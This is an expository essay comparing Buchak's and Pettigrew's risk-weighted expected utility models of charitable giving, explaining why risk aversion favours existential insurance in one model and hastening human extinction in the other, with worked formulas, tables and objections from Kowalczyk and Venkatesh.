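# Buchak and Pettigrew on risk aversion and human extinction

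## What is the dispute, and what does risk aversion mean in it?

Risk aversion is a preference for safer options over gambles that are better on average. Economists usually study it in choices about money, such as whether to buy insurance. Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton, and Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, have each studied it in choices about charitable giving, when some donations would change the odds of human extinction, or of a very good or very bad future. Both use a rule for choosing under uncertainty that Buchak developed, called risk-weighted expected utility (REU).

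Buchak and Pettigrew reach results that look opposite. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, finds that risk aversion favours programmes that make a catastrophe less likely, such as campaigns against nuclear weapons, over health programmes that do as much good on average. Pettigrew (2024), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, finds that risk aversion can favour bringing humanity to an end sooner. The two models describe the possible futures differently, and in Pettigrew's the worst outcome is a very long future full of misery, which extinction would prevent. Pettigrew does not advise hastening extinction. The paper challenges longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future, and Pettigrew remains agnostic about what we should conclude from the argument.

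### The argument from expected value

The longtermist argument Pettigrew considers goes back to the last pages of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. A steady population of 10 billion would then live 10 billion billion (10^19) years of human life, and extinction now would prevent nearly all of them. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022), the first version of the paper, compares two uses of the same donation. If the money goes to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticidal nets, it has a 90% chance of saving ten young children who will each live another 70 years, and a 10% chance of doing nothing. The expected gain is 0.9 × 700 = 630 life years. If the money goes to a fund that works against extinction, it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion (10^-15). At least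 9 × 10^18 life years are at stake, so the expected gain is about 9,000. A donor who wants the most expected life years should therefore choose the fund, even though the donation will almost certainly make no difference.

Pettigrew stipulates the figure of 10^-15, and the comparison depends on it. If the fund were fifteen times less effective, the nets would do more good. But the form of the argument matters more here than the figure. It combines a view about value with a rule for choosing. The view is that every further year of life adds the same amount of good. (Pettigrew soon replaces life years with total pleasure minus total pain, since a year of misery is no gain.) The rule tells the donor to maximise the average.

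Pettigrew grants the view about value and argues against the rule. Consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results, ranks outcomes from worse to better, but it does not follow that it ranks gambles among those outcomes by their average value. On Pettigrew's account, consequentialism supplies the ends of moral action, and we need a theory of decision to pick the means when we are uncertain what our acts will cause.

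### Expected utility and risk-weighted expected utility

The standard theory of decision is expected utility theory. "Utility" in this debate means the moral value of an outcome, not a person's satisfaction with it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Buchak uses the example of a trip to the beach to explain the theory and her departure from it. The trip has a utility of 2 if the weather is cold (probability 0.2), 3 if it is warm (probability 0.4) and 6 if it is hot (probability 0.4). Its expected utility is (0.2 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 6) = 4.

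We can reach the same number by considering how likely the trip is to reach each level of utility, rather than how likely each outcome is. The trip will certainly yield at least 2. With probability 0.8 it will yield at least 1 more, because the weather will be warm or hot. With probability 0.4 it will yield a further 3. Weighting each amount by its probability gives 2 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.4 × 3) = 4.

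Calculating the value this way doesn't change the result, but it shows where an attitude to risk could come in. Someone who cares most about the worse outcomes might give the two improvements less than their full weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Buchak supposes that the weights fall to 0.64 and 0.16, the squares of the probabilities. The trip is then worth 2 + (0.64 × 1) + (0.16 × 3) = 3.12. This person still thinks hot weather is just as likely, but gives that chance less weight when evaluating the trip.

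The general formula follows the same steps. List the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, with utilities u(x₁) to u(xₙ) and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Then:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The risk function r turns the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a weight. Buchak requires that r(0) = 0, that r(1) = 1 and that r never falls as the probability rises. Within these limits, people can have different risk functions without being irrational. If r(x) = x, the formula reduces to expected utility. As with expected utility, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the ranking of options unchanged.

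Pettigrew writes the formula differently, though it comes to the same thing. The weight of an outcome is r of the chance of doing at least that well, minus r of the chance of doing better. For the beach, with r(x) = x², the weights are these:

| Weather | Utility | Probability | Chance of at least this utility | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| Warm | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 |
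| Hot | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Warm and hot weather are equally likely, yet warm weather gets three times the weight, so an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. Buchak's theory generalises an earlier one of this kind, which the economist John Quiggin published in 1982.

A person is risk averse in Buchak's sense (she says "risk-avoidant") if their risk function is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so that small probabilities shrink proportionally more than large ones. Pettigrew uses a simple family of risk functions, r(x) = x^k, in which the exponent k measures the degree of risk aversion. A person is risk neutral if k is 1, risk averse if it is higher, and risk inclined if it is lower.

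These functions reduce the weight of a very unlikely best outcome far more than they increase the weight of an equally unlikely worst outcome. If k = 1.5 and the best possible outcome has a probability of one in a million, its weight is one in a billion, a thousandth of what expected utility theory would give it. If the worst possible outcome has that same probability, its weight is about 1.5 in a million, only slightly more than expected utility theory would give it. This difference has a large effect in a debate about the far future, where the best and worst cases are both very improbable.

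Buchak's article also discusses ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose probabilities are not precisely known. A person can be averse to risk but not to ambiguity, or the reverse. Pettigrew's basic model gives every outcome an exact probability, so the contrast between the two papers concerns risk.

### Why diminishing returns are not enough

Expected utility theory can explain why people avoid risk by diminishing marginal utility, without a risk function. Suppose someone would rather have $50 than an even chance of $25 or $75. The gamble also averages $50, but if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, losing $25 would lower her utility more than gaining $25 would raise it.

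That explanation does not work for the longtermist argument, in which the last happy year of life adds exactly as much value as the first. If gambles are already measured in utility, an expected utility maximiser must be indifferent between any two with the same average, so risk aversion about value itself needs a different explanation.

Pettigrew isolates risk aversion with the case of Sheila, a birdwatcher who cares only about pleasure and gets the same amount of it from each new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, which she thinks equally likely. Under expected utility theory she should choose the second reserve, because its expected number of new species is 50. Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for her to choose the first. Her returns do not diminish, so only risk aversion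 can explain that choice. Under REU the gamble is worth r(0.5) × 100, so she should choose the first reserve whenever r(0.5) is below 0.49, and an exponent just above 1.03 is enough to make it so.

Pettigrew's result about extinction requires more risk aversion than that, with an exponent k of about 1.5. For someone with k = 1.5, Sheila's gamble is worth 100 × 0.5^1.5, or about 35 species for sure. An 80% chance of 100 species is worth about 72, and a 10% chance only about 3. Pettigrew calls this level of risk aversion moderate, though it cuts the value of a one-in-ten chance by more than two thirds, which some readers may consider more than moderate. But Pettigrew expects most people to accept that someone may take 30 units of a good for sure over an even chance of 100 or nothing, even when every unit adds the same utility. That preference requires an exponent of at least roughly 1.74, so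 if it is permissible, an exponent of 1.5 is too.

It is less clear how much the bird case proves. Most people's pleasure would fade well before the hundredth species, and our sympathy with Sheila may rest on assuming, without noticing, that hers would too.

The older case against expected utility theory avoids this difficulty. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of options. In the usual version, the first pair is:

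- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

Many people choose A. The other pair is:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Here many of the same people choose D. If we set the utility of getting nothing at zero, an expected utility maximiser prefers A to B only if 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and prefers D to C only if the first amount is smaller than the second. No assignment of utilities meets both conditions, whether or not each extra dollar adds less utility than the last.

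REU allows both preferences. Let r(x) = x², and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Then A is worth 1 and B about 0.99, while C is worth about 0.012 and D 0.02. A small added chance of ending up with nothing matters a lot when the alternative is a guaranteed million, and much less when ending up with nothing is already likely. Buchak cites the Allais preferences to show that a convex risk function leads to choices that diminishing marginal utility cannot produce, and so is not just another way of representing it. The case does not settle whether those choices are rational, since defenders of expected utility theory can answer that they are mistakes.

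### How the two papers came about

Buchak's work came first. She presented it in 2019 as the Derek Parfit Memorial Lecture at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. The institute issued it as a working paper in 2022, and the journal *Utilitas* published it online in May 2023.

In a footnote to the January 2022 draft, Pettigrew reports the lecture's conclusions that, with a fixed pot of money, we should try to avert extinction rather than improve the health of people alive now, but should improve their health rather than raise the chance of a wonderful long-term future. Pettigrew describes the effective altruist claims that Buchak questions in the lecture as "related but different" from the ones at issue in the draft. By August 2022 Pettigrew had given the paper its present title, dropped the comparison of 630 with 9,000 life years, and changed some of the numbers in the model. *The Monist*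 published the final version in 2024, followed in the same issue by a reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024).

Buchak's article is not a reply to Pettigrew's drafts, although it appeared in print after they were circulating. Buchak does not mention the argument about extinction in any footnote, and Pettigrew's name appears only in the reference list, in the title of a 2015 paper in which Buchak replied to earlier criticism of her theory. In the footnote on Buchak, Pettigrew reports her conclusions without explaining why the same rule leads to such different advice.

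## How do Buchak and Pettigrew reach opposite results?

Buchak and Pettigrew reach opposite results because the worst outcome differs between their models. Buchak's worst outcome is a catastrophe such as nuclear war, which a donation can make less likely. In Pettigrew's model, it is the long future of misery, which becomes slightly more likely whenever a donation helps to prevent extinction.

### Three programmes with the same average

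Buchak compares three kinds of programme. A steady increase programme is almost certain to do a small amount of good. Examples are the Against Malaria Foundation and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to people in need. Existential insurance lowers the probability of a massively bad event, or reduces the harm if it happens. Examples are the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and campaigns for better precautions against pandemics. An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of a massively good event that is now unlikely, such as the indefinite extension of human life or the colonisation of Mars, which SpaceX is pursuing.

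In these definitions, "massively bad" means only that the event is much worse than most of the other things that could happen.

The model itself is a toy, because Buchak thinks realistic numbers would be too large or too small to picture. If the donor does nothing, the world ends up with a bad event (utility −100), a neutral one (0) or a good one (100). Buchak leaves the probabilities of the bad and good events open, so suppose that each is 5%. The steady programme adds about 1.11 to the neutral outcome and nothing to the other two. The insurance moves one percentage point of probability from the bad event to the neutral one, and the lottery ticket moves one percentage point from the neutral event to the good one. Each programme adds exactly 1 to expected utility, so an expected utility maximiser has no preference among them. A risk-averse donor does, as the last column shows for the risk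 function r(x) = x²:

| Option | Bad event | Neutral event | Good event | Gain in expected utility | Gain in REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No donation | 5% | 90%, worth 0 | 5% | – | – |
| Existential insurance | 4% | 91%, worth 0 | 5% | 1 | 1.91 |
| Steady increase | 5% | 90%, worth 1.11 | 5% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 5% | 89%, worth 0 | 6% | 1 | 0.11 |

With no donation, the world is sure to be worth at least −100. It has a 95% chance of being at least 100 better than that, and a 5% chance of being a further 100 better. Squaring these probabilities gives a value of −100 + 90.25 + 0.25 = −9.5. The insurance raises the first probability from 0.95 to 0.96, so its square rises from 0.9025 to 0.9216, and multiplying the difference by 100 gives a gain of 1.91. The lottery ticket raises the second probability from 0.05 to 0.06, so its square rises from 0.0025 to 0.0036, a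 gain of only 0.11. An extra percentage point is therefore worth about 17 times as much at the bottom of the range as at the top.

The order does not depend on squaring or on the figure of 5%. Splitting the insurance's 91% chance of a neutral outcome into a 90% chance of something slightly better and a 1% chance of the bad event gives the steady programme. Splitting the steady programme's 90% chance into an 89% chance of something slightly worse and a 1% chance of the good event gives the lottery ticket. Each step spreads the outcomes further apart without changing their average. As Buchak points out, anyone who dislikes such spreads in utility must rank the insurance first and the lottery ticket last, whether or not they accept REU. A risk-inclined donor has the reverse ranking.

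So donors cannot rank the steady programme first on the basis of either a liking for risk or a dislike of it. This is surprising, as Buchak says, because a cautious donor might well expect to prefer bed nets. But the rule applies to how the whole world might turn out, and the nets don't change the chance of nuclear war, so a donor who is sure of having helped still faces the same 5% chance of disaster. The first half of Buchak's article, on splitting donations, contains a similar case. Risk-averse donors usually do better to divide their money between charities whose successes are not closely linked, but may do better to give it all to one charity if it protects against a danger already present in the world.

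### How far the ranking reaches

The three programmes have equal expected utility only because Buchak stipulates it. When real programmes differ in expected utility, her result gives only the direction in which risk aversion shifts their relative value. The toy numbers show roughly how large the shift can be. With r(x) = x², the insurance would match the steady programme even if it cut the risk of the bad event by only a little over half a percentage point, while the lottery ticket would have to raise the chance of the good event by more than six points. The examples also need an argument that nuclear war would be far worse than the status quo, in which people already live in poverty and die early. Buchak notes that this depends on a theory of value that adds up harms and benefits across people.

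Extremely risk-averse people are an exception. Suppose a health programme added exactly 1 in every state, including the bad one. Someone who looks only at the worst case would choose it over insurance that reduces the risk of nuclear war without removing it, because the worst case is −99 with the programme and −100 with the insurance. Buchak mentions this exception in a footnote. It has little practical importance because, with a 5% chance of the bad event and a risk function of the form x^k, k would have to exceed 100 for it to apply.

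Ambiguity is a more serious complication. Nobody knows how much a donation to a campaign against nuclear weapons changes the odds of a war. Buchak represents this by replacing the one percentage point with a range centred on it. The donor calculates the value of each option at the bottom and top of the range, then takes a weighted average of the two. Ambiguity-averse donors give more than half the weight to the lower value.

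Suppose the range runs from zero to two percentage points and the lower value gets three quarters of the weight. For a risk-neutral donor, the insurance and the lottery ticket now add 0.5 each, while the steady programme still adds 1. If the donor is also risk averse, with r(x) = x², the steady programme adds 1.00, narrowly ahead of the insurance at 0.96, and the lottery ticket adds 0.06. If the range is narrower, from half a point to one and a half, the insurance adds 1.43 for this risk-averse donor and is clearly first again.

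Buchak's general result follows the same pattern. Someone averse to both risk and ambiguity ranks the lottery ticket last, except in one degenerate case, and the order of the other two depends on which aversion is stronger. Only someone averse to ambiguity can rank the steady programme first. This limits what we can infer about actual charities, because the evidence on bed nets is much better than the evidence on preventing nuclear war. But it does not help the case for hastening extinction, which rests on a different account of what might happen.

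### Four futures and two charities

In the January 2022 draft, Pettigrew divides the possible futures into four. In the long happy future, 10 billion people at a time live lives of extraordinary pleasure for a billion years. The long miserable future has the same length and population, but most people suffer without relief, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. In the third, humanity goes extinct within a century, after a period of mediocre happiness. The fourth covers everything good but not great, such as a long mediocre future, or a happy one that ends after a thousand years.

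One unit of utility is a year of human life at the extraordinary level, and non-existence has a utility of zero. Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the best and worst long futures have utilities of equal size and opposite sign.

The donor can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, which works for a long happy future, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity. The last two columns show how each donation changes the probabilities, in units of one in ten billion (10^-10):

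| Future | Utility | Probability with no donation | Change from Quiet End Foundation | Change from Happy Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | −2 | +3 |
| Middling | 10^13 | about 99.9% | −2 | +2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in a thousand | +6 | −6 |
| Long miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | −2 | +1 |

The most important entry is the +1 at the bottom right. Pettigrew argues that people who work for a long happy future may make it long without making it happy. Some of their work might also raise the risk of misery directly. Pettigrew compares this to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make viruses more dangerous to prepare treatments and vaccines, and so create something that a malicious person could steal. He sees a similar danger in AI safety and nuclear safety research, since imagining the most devastating uses of a technology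 may provide a blueprint for them.

Expected utility theory still favours the Happy Future Fund. The fund adds three units of probability to the best future and only one to the worst, for a net gain of about 2 billion years of extraordinary life. The Quiet End Foundation causes a net loss of only about 2,000 such years, because its effects on the best and worst futures cancel out.

With a risk function of x^1.5, the order reverses. Pettigrew's totals, rounded, are 9,983.0 billion for the Quiet End Foundation, 9,980.0 billion for doing nothing and 9,978.5 billion for the Happy Future Fund. The reversal has the same cause as the preference for insurance in Buchak's model. A small change in the probability of the worst future now counts for about 1.5 times its size, and a small change in the probability of the best future for about 0.0015 times its size. The fund's effect on the long happy future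 adds only 4.5 million to its total, and its effect on the long miserable future subtracts 1.5 billion.

Pettigrew admits that these assignments are speculative, and one of them is hard to defend. The Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of a long happy future and a long miserable one by the same amount, although the happy one starts out a thousand times more likely. It therefore removes a fifth of the risk of the miserable future but only 1/5,000 of the chance of the happy one. Nothing in the description of the charity explains why it would be so good at preventing misery in particular.

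The assumption also has the strange consequence that the risk-averse donor should give money to the Quiet End Foundation while hoping that it never fully succeeds. Certain extinction would be worth 1 million on this scale, compared with almost 10 trillion for the status quo.

### The published version

The August 2022 revision removes this problem and uses the same numbers as Pettigrew's 2024 article. Extinction within a century now has a probability of one in a hundred, the long happy future one in 100,000 and the long miserable future one in 10 million. The utility of the middling future falls to 10^11 and the utility of extinction to 10^4. The long happy future is only a hundred times more likely than the long miserable one, and Pettigrew presents that advantage as a concession to longtermists, who expect the historical rise in well-being to continue.

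The more important change is that each charity now shifts the probability of extinction by the same amount, the Happy Future Fund downwards and the Quiet End Foundation upwards. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion to how likely they already were. We no longer need to suppose that either charity has a special effect on misery, because making humanity more likely to survive makes every kind of survival more likely, including the worst.

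The text gives the size of the shift as "one in ten thousand", but the formulas use 1/10^5, which is one in 100,000. The formulas are evidently what Pettigrew intended, since they yield the gain of about 1 billion units that the text reports for the Happy Future Fund. The table breaks down the fund's effect by future, in millions of units:

| Future | Change in probability | Effect on expected utility | Effect on REU (k = 1.5) |
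|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | +1.01 × 10^-10 | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Middling | +1.00 × 10^-5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Extinction within a century | −1.00 × 10^-5 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long miserable | +1.01 × 10^-12 | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Total | 0 | +1,001 | −8.9 |

The Quiet End Foundation has almost exactly the reverse effects, so it lowers expected utility by about 1 billion units and raises REU by 8.9 million. The long happy future gains a hundred times as much probability as the long miserable one, but each unit of that probability counts only about 1/316 as much. If we left out the last row, the risk-averse donor would favour the Happy Future Fund too.

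The donor's wish to help the Quiet End Foundation is now at least consistent. At k = 1.5, the status quo has an REU of about −1.1 trillion and certain extinction has an REU of 10,000, so this donor prefers extinction within the century to the status quo. Under expected utility theory, the status quo is worth about 99 trillion. With k = 1.5, a one in 10 million chance of a long miserable future is enough to make the status quo worse than extinction, which is a very large effect for a degree of risk aversion that Pettigrew calls moderate.

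### Which charity is the insurance?

Buchak defines insurance as something that lowers the probability of an outcome far worse than nearly all the others. The Quiet End Foundation does this, so it comes closer to existential insurance than the Happy Future Fund does. The Happy Future Fund raises the probability of a massively good outcome, as a lottery ticket does, but also slightly raises the probability of the worst one. A risk-averse donor who uses Pettigrew's list of futures is therefore following Buchak's advice to buy insurance. The two results conflict only if we assume that the insurance must be against extinction.

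This conflict can't arise in Buchak's model, because each existential programme in it moves probability between the neutral event and one extreme. The bad event in the model is also as far below the neutral one as the good event is above it. Pettigrew puts extinction only 10^11 below the middling future, a hundred-millionth of the gap between the middling future and either long extreme. Almost all the value of preventing extinction therefore comes from how it changes the probabilities of the two extremes.

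### What Pettigrew concludes

The argument's premises are that the value of a future is its total pleasure minus its total pain, that REU is the right rule for choosing, and that donors should apply it with their own attitude to risk. If these are true, then given the model's probabilities, someone with an exponent above 1.5 ought to give to the Quiet End Foundation. A second version of the argument extends this to donors who are not risk averse themselves. Pettigrew has no reply to those who accept the conclusion, but one could also treat it as proof that a premise is false.

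Pettigrew does not settle on either response. By the end of the January draft, Pettigrew has found no mistake in the argument but hopes there is one. Pettigrew also concludes that an argument for hastening extinction casts doubt on the longtermists' own argument when the two are so similar. By August Pettigrew is more guarded, and hopes only that readers will think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions and will not redirect their donations or abandon effective altruism.

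## Which assumptions decide the answer?

Both results follow because a risk-averse donor gives the most weight to improving the worst outcomes. We can use the REU formula to calculate how much more weight these improvements get. Suppose a donation moves a small amount of probability from one outcome to the next better one. The gain is the probability moved, times the difference in utility, times the slope of the risk function at the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. For r(x) = x^k, the slope is k × x^(k−1). It is close to k near the bottom of the ranking and, if the best outcomes are very unlikely, close to zero near the top.

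In Pettigrew's 2024 model, with k = 1.5, the slope for the step from extinction to the middling future is about 1.49, close to its maximum of 1.5. The donor therefore still gives nearly full weight to the loss of a middling future. The disagreement must come from the models' different assumptions about the world and about the donor's choices.

### What the models assume differently

Pettigrew's model includes an outcome worse than the catastrophe, while Buchak's does not, but this difference alone does not reverse the advice. If the Happy Future Fund moved probability only from extinction to the middling future, as Buchak's insurance moves it from the bad event to the neutral one, the fund would be better than doing nothing at any level of risk aversion.

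Pettigrew's result also depends on the assumption that probability taken from extinction spreads across all the futures in which humanity survives. At k = 1.5, the tiny share that goes to the long miserable future takes away ten times as much value as the middling future's share adds.

Proportional spreading is a natural starting point, since someone who prevents a pandemic does not get to choose what humanity does afterwards. But it is not neutral, because it treats the way we avoid extinction as irrelevant to what comes next. If countries avoid a nuclear war by learning to cooperate, the surviving world may well be better than average, whereas if they avoid it by submitting to a single tyrant, it may be worse.

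The options also differ, since Buchak never considers hastening extinction. If we removed the Quiet End Foundation from Pettigrew's list, the donor with k = 1.5 would still prefer doing nothing to giving to the Happy Future Fund. Giving to bed nets would be better than either, because Pettigrew supposes that the same money might save a hundred young children and so add about 7,000 years of life. That is far less than the 8.9 million units the Quiet End Foundation adds to REU. Without a charity that hastens extinction, the argument would support ordinary global health work over longtermist projects, which is a much less alarming conclusion.

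### A condition for favouring extinction

In the January 2022 draft, Pettigrew gives a general condition under which expected utility theory favours the Happy Future Fund, but he uses particular numbers for REU. We can also derive a general condition for REU in the 2024 model. Neither Buchak nor Pettigrew states this condition or works through the four cases in the table below.

Let p, q and s be the probabilities of the long happy, middling and long miserable futures. Let w, v, u and −t be the utilities of the long happy future, the middling future, extinction and the long miserable future. Then:

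REU = −t + r(1 − s) × (u + t) + r(p + q) × (v − u) + r(p) × (w − v)

A donation that makes extinction slightly more likely shrinks p, q and s by the same small fraction. The chance of avoiding misery, 1 − s, rises by that fraction of s. The chance of a middling future or better falls by that fraction of p + q, and the chance of a long happy future falls by that fraction of p. We multiply each change by the slope of the risk function, written r′, and by the difference in utility. The fraction appears in every term, so it cancels. The donation raises REU when:

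s × r′(1 − s) × (u + t) > (p + q) × r′(p + q) × (v − u) + p × r′(p) × (w − v)

The left side is the benefit of making misery less likely. The right side is the cost of making the middling and long happy futures less likely. For r(x) = x^k, after dividing both sides by k, the condition becomes:

s × (1 − s)^(k−1) × (u + t) > (p + q)^k × (v − u) + p^k × (w − v)

With the 2024 numbers, the left side is about 10^12 and the first term on the right is about 10^11. Neither changes much as k rises. The last term falls from 10^14 at k = 1 to about 3 × 10^11 at k = 1.5. The two sides are equal when k is about 1.41, slightly below Pettigrew's value of 1.5.

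| Case | Long happy | Long miserable | Extinction | Utility of middling future | Exponent needed to favour extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 numbers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10^11 | about 1.41 |
| The same, with misery less likely | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in a billion | 1% | 10^11 | about 69 |
| A good future is likely | 50% | 0.5% | 10% | 10^11 | about 7.7 |
| January 2022 numbers, with proportional spreading | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 10^13 | about 6,900 |

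The second case changes only the probability of misery, which falls to a twentieth of its former value. The benefit of avoiding misery is then about 5 × 10^10, less than the loss from giving up the middling future. More risk aversion hardly strengthens the case for extinction, because the middling future or better has a 99% chance of happening and so keeps nearly all its weight. Once the probability of misery falls below about one in 100 million, no moderate exponent is enough to make a donor favour extinction. At k = 1.5, the result already reverses when that probability falls below about one in 24 million.

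The historical rise in well-being is some reason to think a long happy future is more likely than a long miserable one, but nothing comparable supports putting the probability of the miserable one at one in 10 million. That figure may be too high, because a regime with enough power to keep billions of people miserable for a billion years could presumably keep them content, and it is not obvious why it would choose misery. On the other hand, people often carry on through terrible lives out of hope, instinct or a sense of duty to others. A society can also cause suffering on a huge scale without aiming at it. Pettigrew points out that the well-being of livestock has plummeted over the past few centuries while their numbers have soared. These considerations make the long miserable future possible, but we can hardly use them to decide whether its probability is one in 10 million or one in 100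 million, and the answer depends on that.

In the third case, a long happy future is again a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, but both are far more probable than before. The exponent needed rises to 7.7, far above 2.6, which is roughly the most that Buchak would count as reasonable. Someone with an exponent of 7.7 would prefer one new species of bird for certain to an even chance of a hundred. Pettigrew's result therefore depends both on how much likelier good futures are than bad ones and on the long happy future being very improbable, so that risk aversion can remove most of its weight. Many longtermists are more hopeful than that, and the argument is much weaker against a longtermist who gives humanity an even chance of a wonderful future.

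The last case uses the numbers from Pettigrew's January 2022 draft but spreads the change proportionally. The Quiet End Foundation then removes less than a billionth of the risk of misery rather than a fifth, and at k = 1.5 it lowers REU by about 9,000 units instead of raising it.

The revised model restores the result by making misery a hundred times as likely and the middling future worth a hundredth as much. Neither change alone would have been enough. The middling future was worth a thousand years of extraordinary life for 10 billion people in the January version, but is worth only ten such years in the revision. At k = 1.5, the result reverses if it is worth more than about 70 years.

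### Pettigrew's own tests

Pettigrew also varies the assumptions, including the utilities, and finds the conclusion fairly robust. Counting animals or artificial minds as well as humans makes little difference, because it adds both beings who would suffer in the long miserable future and beings who would flourish in the long happy one. If the extra beings exist only in the futures where humanity survives, the gap between the charities widens in favour of the Quiet End Foundation.

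A more promising reply adds value only to the long happy future. Its art, science and philosophy might be good in themselves, apart from the pleasure they bring, and the long miserable future need not contain anything that is bad in the same way. Pettigrew calculates that this reply succeeds if such achievements multiply the value of the long happy future by more than about 2.5 when k = 1.5, or more than about 8 when k = 1.6. The condition above gives slightly higher thresholds, about 2.9 and 9.

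One could also hold that the existence of intelligent beings or moral agents is good whatever they do. This would make even the long miserable future less bad, and might reverse the result. Pettigrew prefers to say that such beings are valuable because of what they can achieve, such as making art or caring for one another, which they never do in the long miserable future. He replies similarly to those who appeal to people's preferences. Most people want humanity to continue, he argues, but only if its future is good on balance, so a billion years of misery would frustrate that wish. He takes the same view of any duty we owe to past generations, who worked and made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would go on.

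Changing the balance between pain and pleasure has a larger effect. According to the January draft, some people think pain can be worse than pleasure can be good, in which case expected utility theory itself might recommend the Quiet End Foundation. With the 2024 probabilities, a risk-neutral donor would have to think the long miserable future about a hundred times as bad as the long happy one is good to favour extinction. A donor with k = 1.5 stops favouring extinction if the long miserable future is less than about 41% as bad as the long happy one is good.

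Pettigrew's figure of 1% for the probability of extinction is lower than the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six and the one in fifty that the forecasting site Metaculus gave in August 2022. Pettigrew finds that the Quiet End Foundation comes out ahead whatever the probability of extinction, provided k is at least 1.5. This is because the probability of extinction affects the condition only through the chance of a middling future or better. Raising the probability of extinction to one in six at the expense of the middling future slightly strengthens the case for extinction. Pettigrew also varies how far a donation can shift the probability of extinction, and the ranking again holds. For small shifts, the size of the shift cancels out of the condition. These two tests therefore show less than they seem to, because they vary numbers that have little or no effect on the result.

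In the remaining test, each charity also spends some of its money on making the surviving futures better. This makes the middling future n times as likely as before, relative to the long miserable future, and the long happy future 2n times as likely. As n rises, the Happy Future Fund overtakes the Quiet End Foundation almost at once if k = 1.5, and when n is nearly 5 if k = 1.7. If k = 2, the Quiet End Foundation is still ahead at n = 9. Pettigrew accepts that the ranking is sensitive in this test, but replies that a donor with k = 2 would need a dramatic improvement in the odds before favouring the Happy Future Fund.

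The limit on n is about 10, and more risk aversion barely raises it. The improvement divides the probability of misery by roughly n, so at n = 10 that probability is about one in 100 million, which is too low for any moderate exponent to make extinction preferable. But because both charities make the same improvement, the test cannot show whether a donor should spend the money on better futures rather than on extinction.

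### Reducing misery without extinction

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise this question. A donor who most wants to avoid a long miserable future could work directly on its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or the persistence of factory farming, war and poverty. Suppose this direct work and the Quiet End Foundation would reduce the probability of such a future by the same amount. The direct work would shift that probability to the middling and long happy futures, while the foundation would shift it to extinction, which is worse than either. The direct work is therefore better whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

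Direct work can match the Quiet End Foundation even if it reduces the risk of misery by less, because only the foundation also takes probability away from the good futures. With the 2024 numbers and k = 1.5, direct work would need to remove 59% as much of the risk of misery as the foundation does, a reduction of about six in 10 trillion, and move that probability to the middling future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that direct work seems more feasible and would probably help people alive today.

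The best reply, which they anticipate, is that extinction is permanent. A campaign against totalitarianism might succeed for a century and then fail, and the long miserable future leaves a billion years for the threat to return. Permanence is an advantage for extinction in principle, but its size depends on whether early improvements in institutions and values tend to last, and neither paper offers evidence on that. Pettigrew also offers no evidence that his charity could painlessly raise the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. He stipulates it, and if we can stipulate that, we can stipulate a modest and lasting effect on the risk of misery.

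Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's other objection is that hastening extinction could make misery more likely. They doubt that the peaceful ending Pettigrew's foundation works for is possible, since everyone would have to take part voluntarily. Realistic attempts would probably be violent, and if one failed, the survivors would live in a worse world with less cooperation between countries. They leave open whether extinction sooner would be better than extinction later if those were the only options, but they hold that there are others.

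Under the 2024 numbers, the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the long miserable future by only about one ten-millionth as much as it raises the probability of extinction. If a side effect of the attempt raised the probability of that future by the same amount, the entire benefit would disappear, however risk averse the donor was.

The Happy Future Fund's result is just as sensitive to small changes in probability. If its work made tyranny less likely by a similarly tiny amount, a risk-averse donor would support it. If safety research gave a malicious person ideas, as Pettigrew fears, the donor would have more reason not to give. Nobody can measure effects this small, so a risk-averse donor cannot use the model to decide which real organisation to support. Even so, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's objections weaken the case for hastening extinction more than the case against preventing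 it. A donor who accepted their objections would give to neither of Pettigrew's charities and would work against misery directly.

### Recent work on extinction and worse futures

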